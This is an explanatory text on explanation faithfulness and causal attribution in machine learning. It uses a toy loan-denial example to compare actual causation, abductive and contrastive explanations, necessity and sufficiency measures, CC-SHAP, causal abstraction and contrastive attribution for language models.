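Gat and colleagues tested their methods on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time. They compared the effect each method estimated for a change with the model's actual response to the human edit. The errors below are averages over 24 changes, five models and three distance measures.

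| Source of the changed review | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review chosen by their matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting the review worked much better than finding a similar real one. Averaging over ten rewrites also helped, as the theory predicts, but not by much. If the ten errors had been independent and centered on zero, averaging would have reduced the typical error by about two-thirds. So the rewrites probably share most of their errors, or some of the error comes from the human edits that served as the standard.

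When the input is text, the researcher also has to decide what else should change with an edit. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to a doctor about a bad cough and a sore throat. A cough can cause a sore throat, so an edit that makes the cough milder could either leave the throat as it was or let it improve. The first edit measures how the cough alone affects the model's output, while the second also includes the effect of the change in the throat. The researcher needs a diagram of what causes what to choose between them. This problem doesn't arise with the lender's formula because we can set each feature directly.

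### Ben's two reasons

Average effects describe a population, so they don't help Ben much with his question about his own application. We can instead run the lender's formula on each changed version of his record.

| Change to Ben's record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | deny |
| no missed payment | 1.0 | deny |
| debt ratio of 40% or less | 1.0 | deny |
| long credit history | 0.8 | deny |
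| no missed payment and debt ratio of 40% or less | 0.2 | approve |

Ben's denial is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more factors are each enough for the output, so changing only one of them leaves the output the same. Lawyers use a "but-for" test of causation, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. On this test, neither the missed payment nor the debt ratio caused Ben's denial. The only single change that moves his score is the one to his credit history, even though that change could never have got him the loan.

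The missed payment and the debt ratio are both good reasons for denying Ben, so a test that misses both looks like a bad one. But researchers have found several ways to count them as reasons while still asking what would happen if the record were different. Ben's case therefore doesn't have to mean that accurate explanations can ignore how the output would change.

### Testing one reason without the other

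Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a fire with the same structure. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match would have burned the whole forest down. The forest would still have burned if the first arsonist had kept his match. But if the second had kept his, the fire would have depended on the first match, so Halpern and Pearl count the first match as an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of this particular event.

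Roughly, their definition has three conditions. The supposed cause and the outcome must both have occurred. There must be some way to set other variables so that the outcome occurs with the supposed cause and doesn't occur without it. The supposed cause must not include anything unnecessary, such as the arsonist sneezing as he dropped the match.

In Ben's case, we set the debt ratio to the low value. He then scores 1.0 with the missed payment and 0.2 without it, so the missed payment is an actual cause of his denial. By the same argument, his debt ratio is also an actual cause. His short credit history isn't, because changing it never changes the decision, whatever the values of the other features.

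If a definition lets people imagine different circumstances, though, it can count too many things as causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a prisoner who will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original Halpern-Pearl definition makes A a cause of the death, because A's action would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. The same problem could arise with a lender's model that denies anyone who has missed a payment, and also anyone who is both under 25 and self-employed. If a 22-year-old employee has missed a payment, the original definition makes her age a cause of her denial.

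Halpern and Pearl tightened their definition in 2005 to handle the prisoner example, but other odd results remained. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, neither definition counts the two people who voted against her as causes of her victory. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, both definitions count those two voters as causes.

Halpern's modified definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Ben's debt ratio was high, so we can't test the missed payment by imagining a low ratio, and the missed payment alone is not a cause of his denial. The missed payment and the high debt ratio together are the cause, because changing both would have got him approved. Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*.

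The two definitions disagree less than this suggests. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original one, and that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under both. He sees merit in each. The original definition counts each match as a cause by itself, while the modified one distinguishes a fire that needed only one match from a fire that needed both. He thinks we can prove that a definition of causation is useful, but not that it is the right one.

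The answer can also depend on how we describe the model. Suppose the lender's program checks for missed payments first and looks at the debt ratio only if there are none. Every applicant gets the same decision as before. But if our description includes this second check, we can hold it at what actually happened to Ben, who never reached it. Without the missed payment he would then have been approved, so the missed payment becomes a full cause and the debt ratio isn't part of one. Halpern makes the same point about the forest fire and considers it a strength, since anyone who includes such a step presumably cares about how the outcome came about. But it means we can't always tell what caused a decision from the inputs and outputs alone.

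### Features that guarantee a decision and features that can flip it

Researchers who use logic to prove statements about models handle Ben's case differently. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines two kinds of feature set. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation*, in a narrower sense than Lipton's or Miller's, is a minimal set of features that can change the output if they vary while the others stay fixed. "Minimal" here means that no feature in the set is superfluous.

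Ben has two abductive explanations, {$M$} and {$D$}, because either one guarantees a score of at least 0.8. He has one contrastive explanation, {$M, D$}, because both must change for him to be approved. For Ana, {$M$} is the only explanation of either kind, so one sentence about her missed payment seemed to cover everything. Ben needs two different statements.

The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) credits this result to Ignatiev and colleagues (2020). *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defines a minimal hitting set as a minimal set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection.

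In Ben's case, a set that hits both {$M$} and {$D$} must contain both features, which gives {$M, D$}. Conversely, either $M$ or $D$ alone hits {$M, D$}, which gives {$M$} and {$D$} again. This works because the denial is still guaranteed if a change to Ben's record leaves any guaranteeing set untouched, so a change that flips the decision must alter at least one feature in every such set. Similarly, a set that contains neither $M$ nor $D$ can't guarantee the denial, because both features are free to vary and the lender could approve him.

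Suppose Ben asks why his score was exactly 1.0 rather than why the lender denied him. His short credit history is a reason for the score, although it was not a reason for the denial, so the abductive explanations are now {$M, H$} and {$D, H$}. He could change the score by changing $H$, which is in both sets, or by changing both $M$ and $D$, one from each set. The contrastive explanations are therefore {$H$} and {$M, D$}.

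It also follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. So people who look for guarantees and people who look for changes will agree on which features are relevant to Ben's denial: his missed payment and his debt ratio, but not his credit history or postcode. Halpern's modified definition gives the same relevant features. If we describe a model only by its inputs and its output, the sets that count as causes under that definition are the contrastive explanations.

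The connection is also useful because, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), computing contrastive explanations and finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest set that guarantees the output. Finding that hitting set is a hard problem in general, but modern solvers can manage it in practice.

### Reporting necessity and sufficiency separately

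Knowing that a feature is relevant doesn't tell us how much it matters. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. When all three features are 1, each is an actual cause of the output under the original definition of actual cause. But $x_1$ has four times the weight of each of the others and is the only one that can flip the output by itself.

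They therefore propose two measures. A feature's *necessity* is how often changing that feature alone changes the output. Its *sufficiency* is how often the output stays the same when we fix that feature and vary the others. (The sufficiency score used in erasure tests is related, but it removes the other features instead of trying different values for them.) For Ana and Ben, each measure is either 0% or 100%.

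| Reason for the denial | Would changing it alone flip the decision? | Does it guarantee the denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's missed payment | yes | yes |
| Ben's missed payment | no | yes |
| Ben's high debt ratio | no | yes |
| Either applicant's short credit history | no | no |

Reporting both facts resolves the puzzle about Ben. The but-for test measures only necessity, and both of his reasons fail it because each is sufficient without the other.

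Mothilal and colleagues measured the necessity and sufficiency of the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. They used 200 test inputs from each of the standard datasets Adult-Income, LendingClub and German-Credit. To measure necessity, they searched for counterfactuals while allowing only one top-ranked feature to change. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let all the others change, and checked how much harder it became to find counterfactuals. They ran the searches with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another.

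The top-ranked features mostly had low necessity and sufficiency. In German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and the figure was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero in both German-Credit and Adult-Income, because the searches could nearly always find a counterfactual without changing the top feature. LendingClub was a partial exception. Its data include a grade that the lending company gives each loan, which LIME ranked first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When the researchers asked for a single counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough. But even in LendingClub, sufficiency measured with DiCE was below 20%.

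Some of this comes from how they set up the test. In German-Credit they compared changing one feature with changing any of the 17 outside the top three, and they acknowledge that the number of features probably explains part of the difference. They also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per input and measured the share that the search found. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so it can supply only one counterfactual by itself. Ana's missed payment would score one in eight on that version of the test, although it is necessary for her denial in the ordinary sense, so the results for a single counterfactual are a fairer guide.

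Features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher generally had higher necessity. In these models, though, the "most important" feature was often neither one that would have changed the decision nor one that guaranteed it. The experiment therefore undermines the assumption that it must be one or the other, and suggests that many predictions depend on combinations of features.

Anyone who reports necessity as a percentage also has to say how they calculated it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that two logically equivalent definitions of necessity give different probabilities. Among the lender's 16 possible applicants, 67% of those denied have missed a payment, while 50% of those who haven't missed a payment get approved. Either figure could be reported as the necessity of a missed payment, but neither shows that clearing the missed payment would have been enough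 for Ana and not for Ben.

### How much of the requirement survives

Ben's case shows that a reason can fail the but-for test and still belong in an accurate explanation. Woodward's definition allows this, because it requires only that *some* intervention would have changed the outcome, and $X$ can stand for several variables at once. If $X$ is Ben's missed payment and debt ratio together, setting both to 0 lowers his score to 0.2, so the explanation meets the definition.

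An accurate explanation of a decision has to depend on how the model responds to some changes, but not to every change. A feature counts as a reason for the decision if some minimal set of changes to the actual record that would have flipped the decision includes a change to that feature. Ben's missed payment and debt ratio are reasons by this test, but his postcode isn't, no matter how often the lender turns down his neighbours.

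The explanation also has to make clear which changes would have changed the decision. "The lender denied you because you missed a payment" gives Ben a real reason, but he would probably conclude, wrongly, that paying on time would have got him the loan. It would be better to tell him that the missed payment and the debt ratio were each enough for a denial, and that the lender would have approved him if neither had been a problem.

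How much of this Ben needs to hear depends partly on what he wants to know. Harding and colleagues note that Woodward's approach leaves open which what-if questions matter, and they think that depends on the listener. If Ben wants a loan next year, he needs to know that he has two problems to fix. An auditor checking that the lender turns down everyone with a missed payment needs to know only that the missed payment guaranteed the denial.

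## Can an explanation match the model's behaviour and still misdescribe how it decides?

The version of the lender's program described earlier checks for a missed payment first and skips the debt ratio if it finds one. A second version could check the debt ratio first and look for a missed payment only if the ratio is 40% or less. Both add 0.8 to the score if they find either problem and 0.2 if the credit history is short, so each applicant gets the same score from both versions.

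The two programs deny Ben for different reasons, though. The payment-first program finds his missed payment and never checks his debt ratio, while the debt-first program finds his high debt ratio and never checks for a missed payment. "The lender denied you because it found a missed payment" is therefore true only if the lender uses the payment-first program. We couldn't tell which program it uses even by running all 16 possible applicants through its system, because both programs would give identical outputs.

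### Behaviour or process

On the behavioural view, this difference doesn't affect faithfulness. An explanation is accurate if it correctly describes how the outputs depend on the inputs, so any explanation is equally accurate for both programs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input. They analyse tests that keep the model fixed and compare its responses to different inputs. They leave out tests that change the model, such as ROAR, which removes features and then retrains. The model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified also makes the difference between the programs irrelevant, since it treats models with the same predictions as having the same reasoning.

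On the process view, an explanation also has to match the computation. This view is closer to the usual definition of faithfulness, which refers to the model's reasoning process. The payment-first program never used Ben's debt ratio, so it is false to say it did, even though the ratio was enough to get him denied.

The two views clashed over attention weights, which many researchers had treated as a built-in explanation of a model. As Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this by looking for different attention-based explanations of similar decisions on the same input. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) criticised this approach and relied more on their own test, which used models that copied another model's predictions. They also argued that some attention-based explanations carry useful information about the model.

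The dispute depends partly on what we think an explanation should describe. If it should describe only behaviour, two models with the same predictions should get the same explanation, so different attention weights are a sign that something is wrong. If it should describe the process, different explanations could both be right, because the two models might work differently, as the lender's two programs do.

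### Consistent answers and explanations

The same question arises when a language model explains its own answer. Researchers usually test these self-explanations by editing the input and checking whether the model's answer and explanation remain consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and training could make the two outputs agree without making the explanation describe what produced the answer.

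They conclude that nobody can judge whether a self-explanation is faithful without examining the model's internals. They also admit that examining them might not be enough, because it is unclear how much the parameters that produce the answer could differ from those that produce the explanation before the explanation stopped being faithful.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require anyone to write edited inputs. It compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation:

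1. Hide random sets of input tokens (words or pieces of words) and use the changes in the probability of the answer to estimate each token's Shapley value.
2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, so that it becomes a share of the total. Call token $j$'s share $a_j$.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results. Call this average share $e_j$.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

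$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Suppose a language model assesses Ben's application, and his missed payment, debt ratio, credit history and postcode have shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the answer and 0.8, 0, 0.2 and 0 for the explanation. CC-SHAP is then about 0.73. The score is below 1 mainly because the debt ratio influenced the answer but not the explanation.

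Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The existing tests disagreed widely. When LLaMA 2-7b had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests that reward a stable answer and 0% on three that reward a change, because it almost never changed its answer when the researchers altered its input or its reasoning.

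On the same task, CC-SHAP was between −0.11 and −0.08 for the base versions of the LLaMA 2 and Mistral models when they explained their answers afterwards, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the chat versions. The Falcon models showed no clear pattern, and model size made no clear difference. Even the best score is far from 1. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, though, and the largest had 40 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

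Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, but one that comes closer to the model's internal workings. It shows which parts of the input affect each output, but we still can't use it to tell the lender's two programs apart. If we replace each removed feature with a "no", Ben's Shapley values under both programs are 0.4 for his missed payment, 0.4 for his debt ratio, 0.2 for his credit history and 0 for his postcode, although each program checked only one of his two problems. To tell the programs apart, we have to examine what happens between the input and the output.

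### Swapping values inside a model

Causal abstraction is a way of testing claims about these intermediate steps. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts it with training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, which doesn't ensure that the two work alike inside. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the idea in detail. In practice, a test has four steps:

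1. Propose a simple algorithm that the model might be using, including its intermediate variables.
2. Map each variable to a part of the model, such as a group of neurons.
3. Run the model on two inputs. Copy the value of one mapped part from the first run into the second, and let the rest of the second run continue from there.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether it predicts the model's output.

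Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. If every possible swap gives the predicted output, the algorithm matches both the model's ordinary outputs and its responses to these internal changes.

We can try this on the lender's two programs. Each program stores two results: whether it found a missed payment and whether it found a high debt ratio. If it skips a check, the result for that check stays at "no". Another applicant, Carla, has no missed payment, a low debt ratio and a long credit history, so both programs would normally approve her. We copy the stored debt result from Ben's run into Carla's and let her run continue.

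| Program | Missed payment found for Ben? | High debt ratio found for Ben? | Carla's decision after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment first | yes | no (skipped) | approve |
| Debt first | no (skipped) | yes | deny |

The swap distinguishes two programs that no test of inputs and outputs could tell apart, but a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee that we have proposed the right algorithm. Suppose the lender uses the payment-first program and we propose the debt-first algorithm. If we swap the debt result between every possible pair of applicants, our algorithm still predicts the right decision 87.5% of the time. It fails only when the copied result comes from someone like Ben, who has both problems, and goes to someone without a missed payment. Only these failures show how the lender decided Ben's case.

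Neural networks don't come with labelled intermediate results, so researchers have to search for the mapping too. One task that Geiger and colleagues discuss involves two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found this algorithm in a trained network. Because the network had spread the information across overlapping groups of neurons, the researchers could not match each variable to its own group. They first had to rotate the space of possible activations, which means describing the same activity with a different set of axes. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which trains the mapping until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

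### A mapping that fits anything

This training creates a problem, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can produce the predicted outputs even if the network doesn't use the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it perfectly. The proof relies on five assumptions:

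- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the layer's state and convert it into whatever intermediate variable the algorithm uses. The lender's payment-first program doesn't meet the second assumption, because it stores the same two results for Ana and Ben, and no mapping could recover Ben's debt ratio from those results. But a network might carry his debt ratio through a layer without using it, and an unrestricted mapping could then make the decision appear to depend on it.

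Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tried to match a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, to the algorithm for comparing pairs. With the most flexible mapping, more than 80% of the swaps gave the predicted output.

They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to choose the name that comes next. A flexible mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear mappings, such as rotations, came close to perfect only for the fully trained large model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's success at the task.

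That seems to favour linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. A linear mapping could miss information that some networks may store non-linearly. A flexible mapping could find it, but might also find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case which mappings to allow.

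In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They note that we could, in principle, use even a contrived mapping to control the network and predict the effects. But they argue that a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much. We usually want to know what the network would do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and a mapping that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

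An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the test sentences contained none of the names used to train the flexible mapping, few of the swaps gave the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Huang and others, who used linear mappings to predict whether language models would handle new versions of a task. For example, the task might be to say whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price given in a different currency in the new version.

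The reply helps, but even if we accept it, passing the swap test isn't enough to show that a network decides in the proposed way. We also need to know which mappings were allowed and whether the result holds for new inputs. Allowing only linear mappings doesn't completely solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear mappings pick out "parasite features", which link causally unrelated features in a way that mimics the variable researchers are looking for.

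### Several accounts of one network

More than one explanation may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. For example, one could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another could check separately for each of the two combinations that should give 1.

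The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the researchers did so in two ways. First, they proposed two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Then they started from the network and looked for circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections, that computed XOR correctly by themselves. They found 85, and each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

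Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

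The circuits are weaker evidence of a conflict than they appear from these numbers. To test a circuit, the researchers removed the rest of the network, so a success shows that the circuit *can* compute XOR, not that the full network relies on it. A network's output could also be overdetermined, like Ben's denial, if several circuits are each enough to produce it. It could then be wrong to call any one of them the circuit that produces the output.

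*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which the evidence isn't enough to determine which of several explanations is right. It recommends addressing overdetermination with more targeted interventions and underspecification with tighter limits on what counts as an explanation. But the two algorithms that passed the swap tests are harder to dismiss, because those tests changed values inside the complete network.

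Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not behave like large language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In those models, circuits with different structures carried out the same function, so some of the conflict between explanations may be only about where in the model that function is carried out. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

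Another response is that we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues that we should judge accounts of a network by how well they help us understand, predict and change it, not by whether they match its one "real" structure.

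This is a good reason to accept accounts at different levels of detail. For example, "the program looks for a serious problem and then adjusts for credit history" is true of both the lender's programs, and so is the formula. But not every account is acceptable. "The program looked at Ben's debt ratio" is true of only one of them, however useful someone finds it.

### When the process matters

People sometimes need to know how a model decides because they plan to change it. Suppose the lender changes its program to send an application to a human reviewer as soon as it finds a missed payment. With the payment-first program, Ben's application goes to a reviewer. With the debt-first program, he still gets an automatic denial, because the program finds his high debt ratio and never checks for a missed payment. The lender couldn't have predicted which would happen from a complete record of the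 old decisions.

Retraining could likewise make two networks diverge if they start with identical outputs but compute them differently. Geiger and colleagues argue that predicting the result requires knowing how a network learns as well as which algorithm it implements now. For retraining, this is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the lender's programs show why models with identical outputs today may differ after a change.

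Knowing the process can also help when the model stays the same but has too many possible inputs to test. Someone with access to the lender's system could check all 16 possible applicants in a few seconds, but nobody could check every input to a language model. If researchers find the algorithm that the model uses, and the algorithm also predicts the model's answers in cases they didn't use to find it, they have a better basis for predicting what the model will do on other inputs.

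Other uses need only behaviour. If Ben wants to know what would have got him approved, the answer for both programs is no missed payment and a debt ratio of 40% or less. An auditor can check whether the postcode flag affects decisions by changing it and comparing the outputs, without knowing how the program works. In both cases, the explanation can be entirely accurate without mentioning the order of the checks. But if the lender tells Ben that it denied him because it *found* a missed payment, it also makes a claim about what its program did, and no one can tell from the outputs alone whether that claim is true.

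## What must a contrastive explanation get right about the alternative it names?

Suppose Ben applies to another lender, which can deny an application, approve it or send it to a human reviewer. Its program gives each outcome a score and picks the highest, and a tie goes to the outcome that is better for the applicant. Let $u$ be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and $v$ be 1 if the debt ratio is above 40%. The scores are

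$$\text{deny} = 2u + v, \qquad \text{review} = 2u, \qquad \text{approve} = 0.$$

Ben has both problems, so deny scores 3, review scores 2 and approve scores 0. The lender denies him.

The missed payment adds more to the deny score than the debt ratio does, so a feature attribution for that score would rank it first. But the missed payment adds just as much to the review score, so it can't explain why the lender denied Ben rather than sending him to a reviewer. A contrastive explanation claims that the factors it names separate the fact from the foil, which is different from claiming that they support the fact.

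| Question | Gap between the scores | Due to the missed payment | Due to the debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why deny rather than review? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Why deny rather than approve? | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An answer that is accurate for one foil is therefore inaccurate for the other. If Ben takes "because of your debt ratio" as the answer to the second question, he might pay off some debt expecting a loan, but he would get a review instead.

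The table explains gaps between scores, though, and Ben can't tell what to change just from seeing that one factor accounts for a large share of a gap. Without the missed payment, deny would still score higher, 1 to 0, so he needs to fix both problems to be approved.

### The difference condition

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. This condition gives the right answer about the reviewer. Ben would still have had a missed payment if the lender had sent him to a reviewer, so the missed payment isn't a difference between the two outcomes.

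Miller's 2018 paper turns the condition into a formal definition. It uses structural models, the systems of equations in which Halpern and Pearl define causes. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates the definition, which pairs the actual values of some variables with alternative values. For an imagined foil, the pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

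1. The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some changed situation, the alternative values would be at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. Every variable in the pair has a different value on each side.
5. The pair includes every variable it can without breaking the other conditions.

The fourth condition is Lipton's. The fifth prevents an explanation from leaving out relevant differences to make itself shorter.

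With review as the foil, the definition picks out only Ben's debt ratio. With approve as the foil, the answer depends on whether we are explaining the decision or a comparison between two scores, so we have to specify that as well as the foil. If we are explaining the decision and look only at the lender's inputs and decisions, the missed payment is not part of the cause, because this lender denies everyone with a high debt ratio. If we are explaining why deny outscored approve, the high debt ratio and the missed payment were each enough to produce that result, so both are parts of the cause and the fifth condition requires us to name both.

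### Separating two classes inside a network

Neural classifiers commonly end with a step that works like this lender's formulas. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and each class has a list of weights, $\mathbf{w}$. The score of a class is the dot product $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, subtract the foil's weights from the fact's to get $\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{fact}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{foil}}$, so that $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ is the gap between the two scores. They then keep only the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{c}$:

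$$C(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}.$$

This discards anything that adds equally to both scores, as Ben's missed payment does for deny and review.

To find out which parts of the input produce the gap, they remove one part at a time. They replace words with a blank token, and they remove a concept such as gender by deleting every direction in $\mathbf{h}$ from which a linear classifier could detect it. If $p$ is a class's probability before the removal and $q$ its probability afterwards, the contrastive effect is

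$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}.$$

When the removed part is a word, a positive value means the word favoured the fact over the foil. To apply this to Ben, we convert his scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. With review as the foil, $\delta$ is 0.23 for the debt ratio and 0 for the missed payment. With approve as the foil, it's 0.07 for the debt ratio and 0.22 for the missed payment.

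These rankings are contrastive because the measure uses only the fact and foil classes, not because of the projection. The measure therefore depends only on the gap $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, which the projection leaves unchanged. Using $\delta$ without the projection would give the same ranking.

Jacovi and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, a language model, which they used to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, they added "Indeed," to the second sentence whenever it followed from the first and "Though," whenever it didn't. The added word separates "follows" from the other two answers but can't separate those two from each other. The method should therefore rank the added word first only when "follows" is the fact or the foil.

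It did what they expected in 98.45% of cases, and in 96.9% and 96.1% when they planted the clue for "contradicts" and "neither" instead. These are good results, but for an artificial clue that we would expect the model to use. They don't show how well the method works when the evidence is spread over many words.

The same task gave a natural example of a factor that matters for only one foil. Models often answer "follows" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing this overlap concept had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neither" but only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". Word overlap is therefore a good explanation of why the model answered "follows" rather than "neither", but a poor explanation of why it didn't answer "contradicts".

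They also studied a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. When it predicted "paralegal", hiding names and pronouns reduced its preference for that label over "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but over "accountant" by only 1.2 and over "composer" by 0.02. Only 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. So the model used names and pronouns mainly to separate two similar jobs with different proportions of men and women. An auditor who compared paralegals only with composers would have missed this almost entirely.

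A null result from the concept-removal method is harder to interpret. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, and removes it just before the model's final step. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may have used a concept even if removing it so late changes nothing.

### Why one word rather than another

A language model chooses the next word from tens of thousands of options, and any option it didn't choose can serve as the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Their contrastive explanation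 highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

They adapted three existing methods by applying them to the difference between the two words' scores instead of the score of the predicted word. The simplest is erasure. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the score of word $y$ after text $x$, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the text with word $i$ blanked out, the contrastive score of word $i$ is

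$$S_i = \left[q(y_{\text{fact}} \mid x) - q(y_{\text{fact}} \mid x_{\neg i})\right] - \left[q(y_{\text{foil}} \mid x) - q(y_{\text{foil}} \mid x_{\neg i})\right].$$

For Ben, this gives exactly the numbers in the table of score gaps. The other two methods use gradients, which approximate the effect of a change without running the model separately for each word. Gradient norm adds up the sizes of the gradients for each word, and gradient × input multiplies the gradients by the numbers that represent the word.

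To test the explanations, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" is the reason for "herself" rather than "himself". They scored each method by how highly it ranked the deciding word, with a score of 1 if the word always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. They ran 12 such tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and the contrastive versions of the methods did better overall. The results for two of the tests on GPT-2 show how much the advantage varied.

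| Method | "Katherine… herself", ordinary | Contrastive | "this mouse", ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
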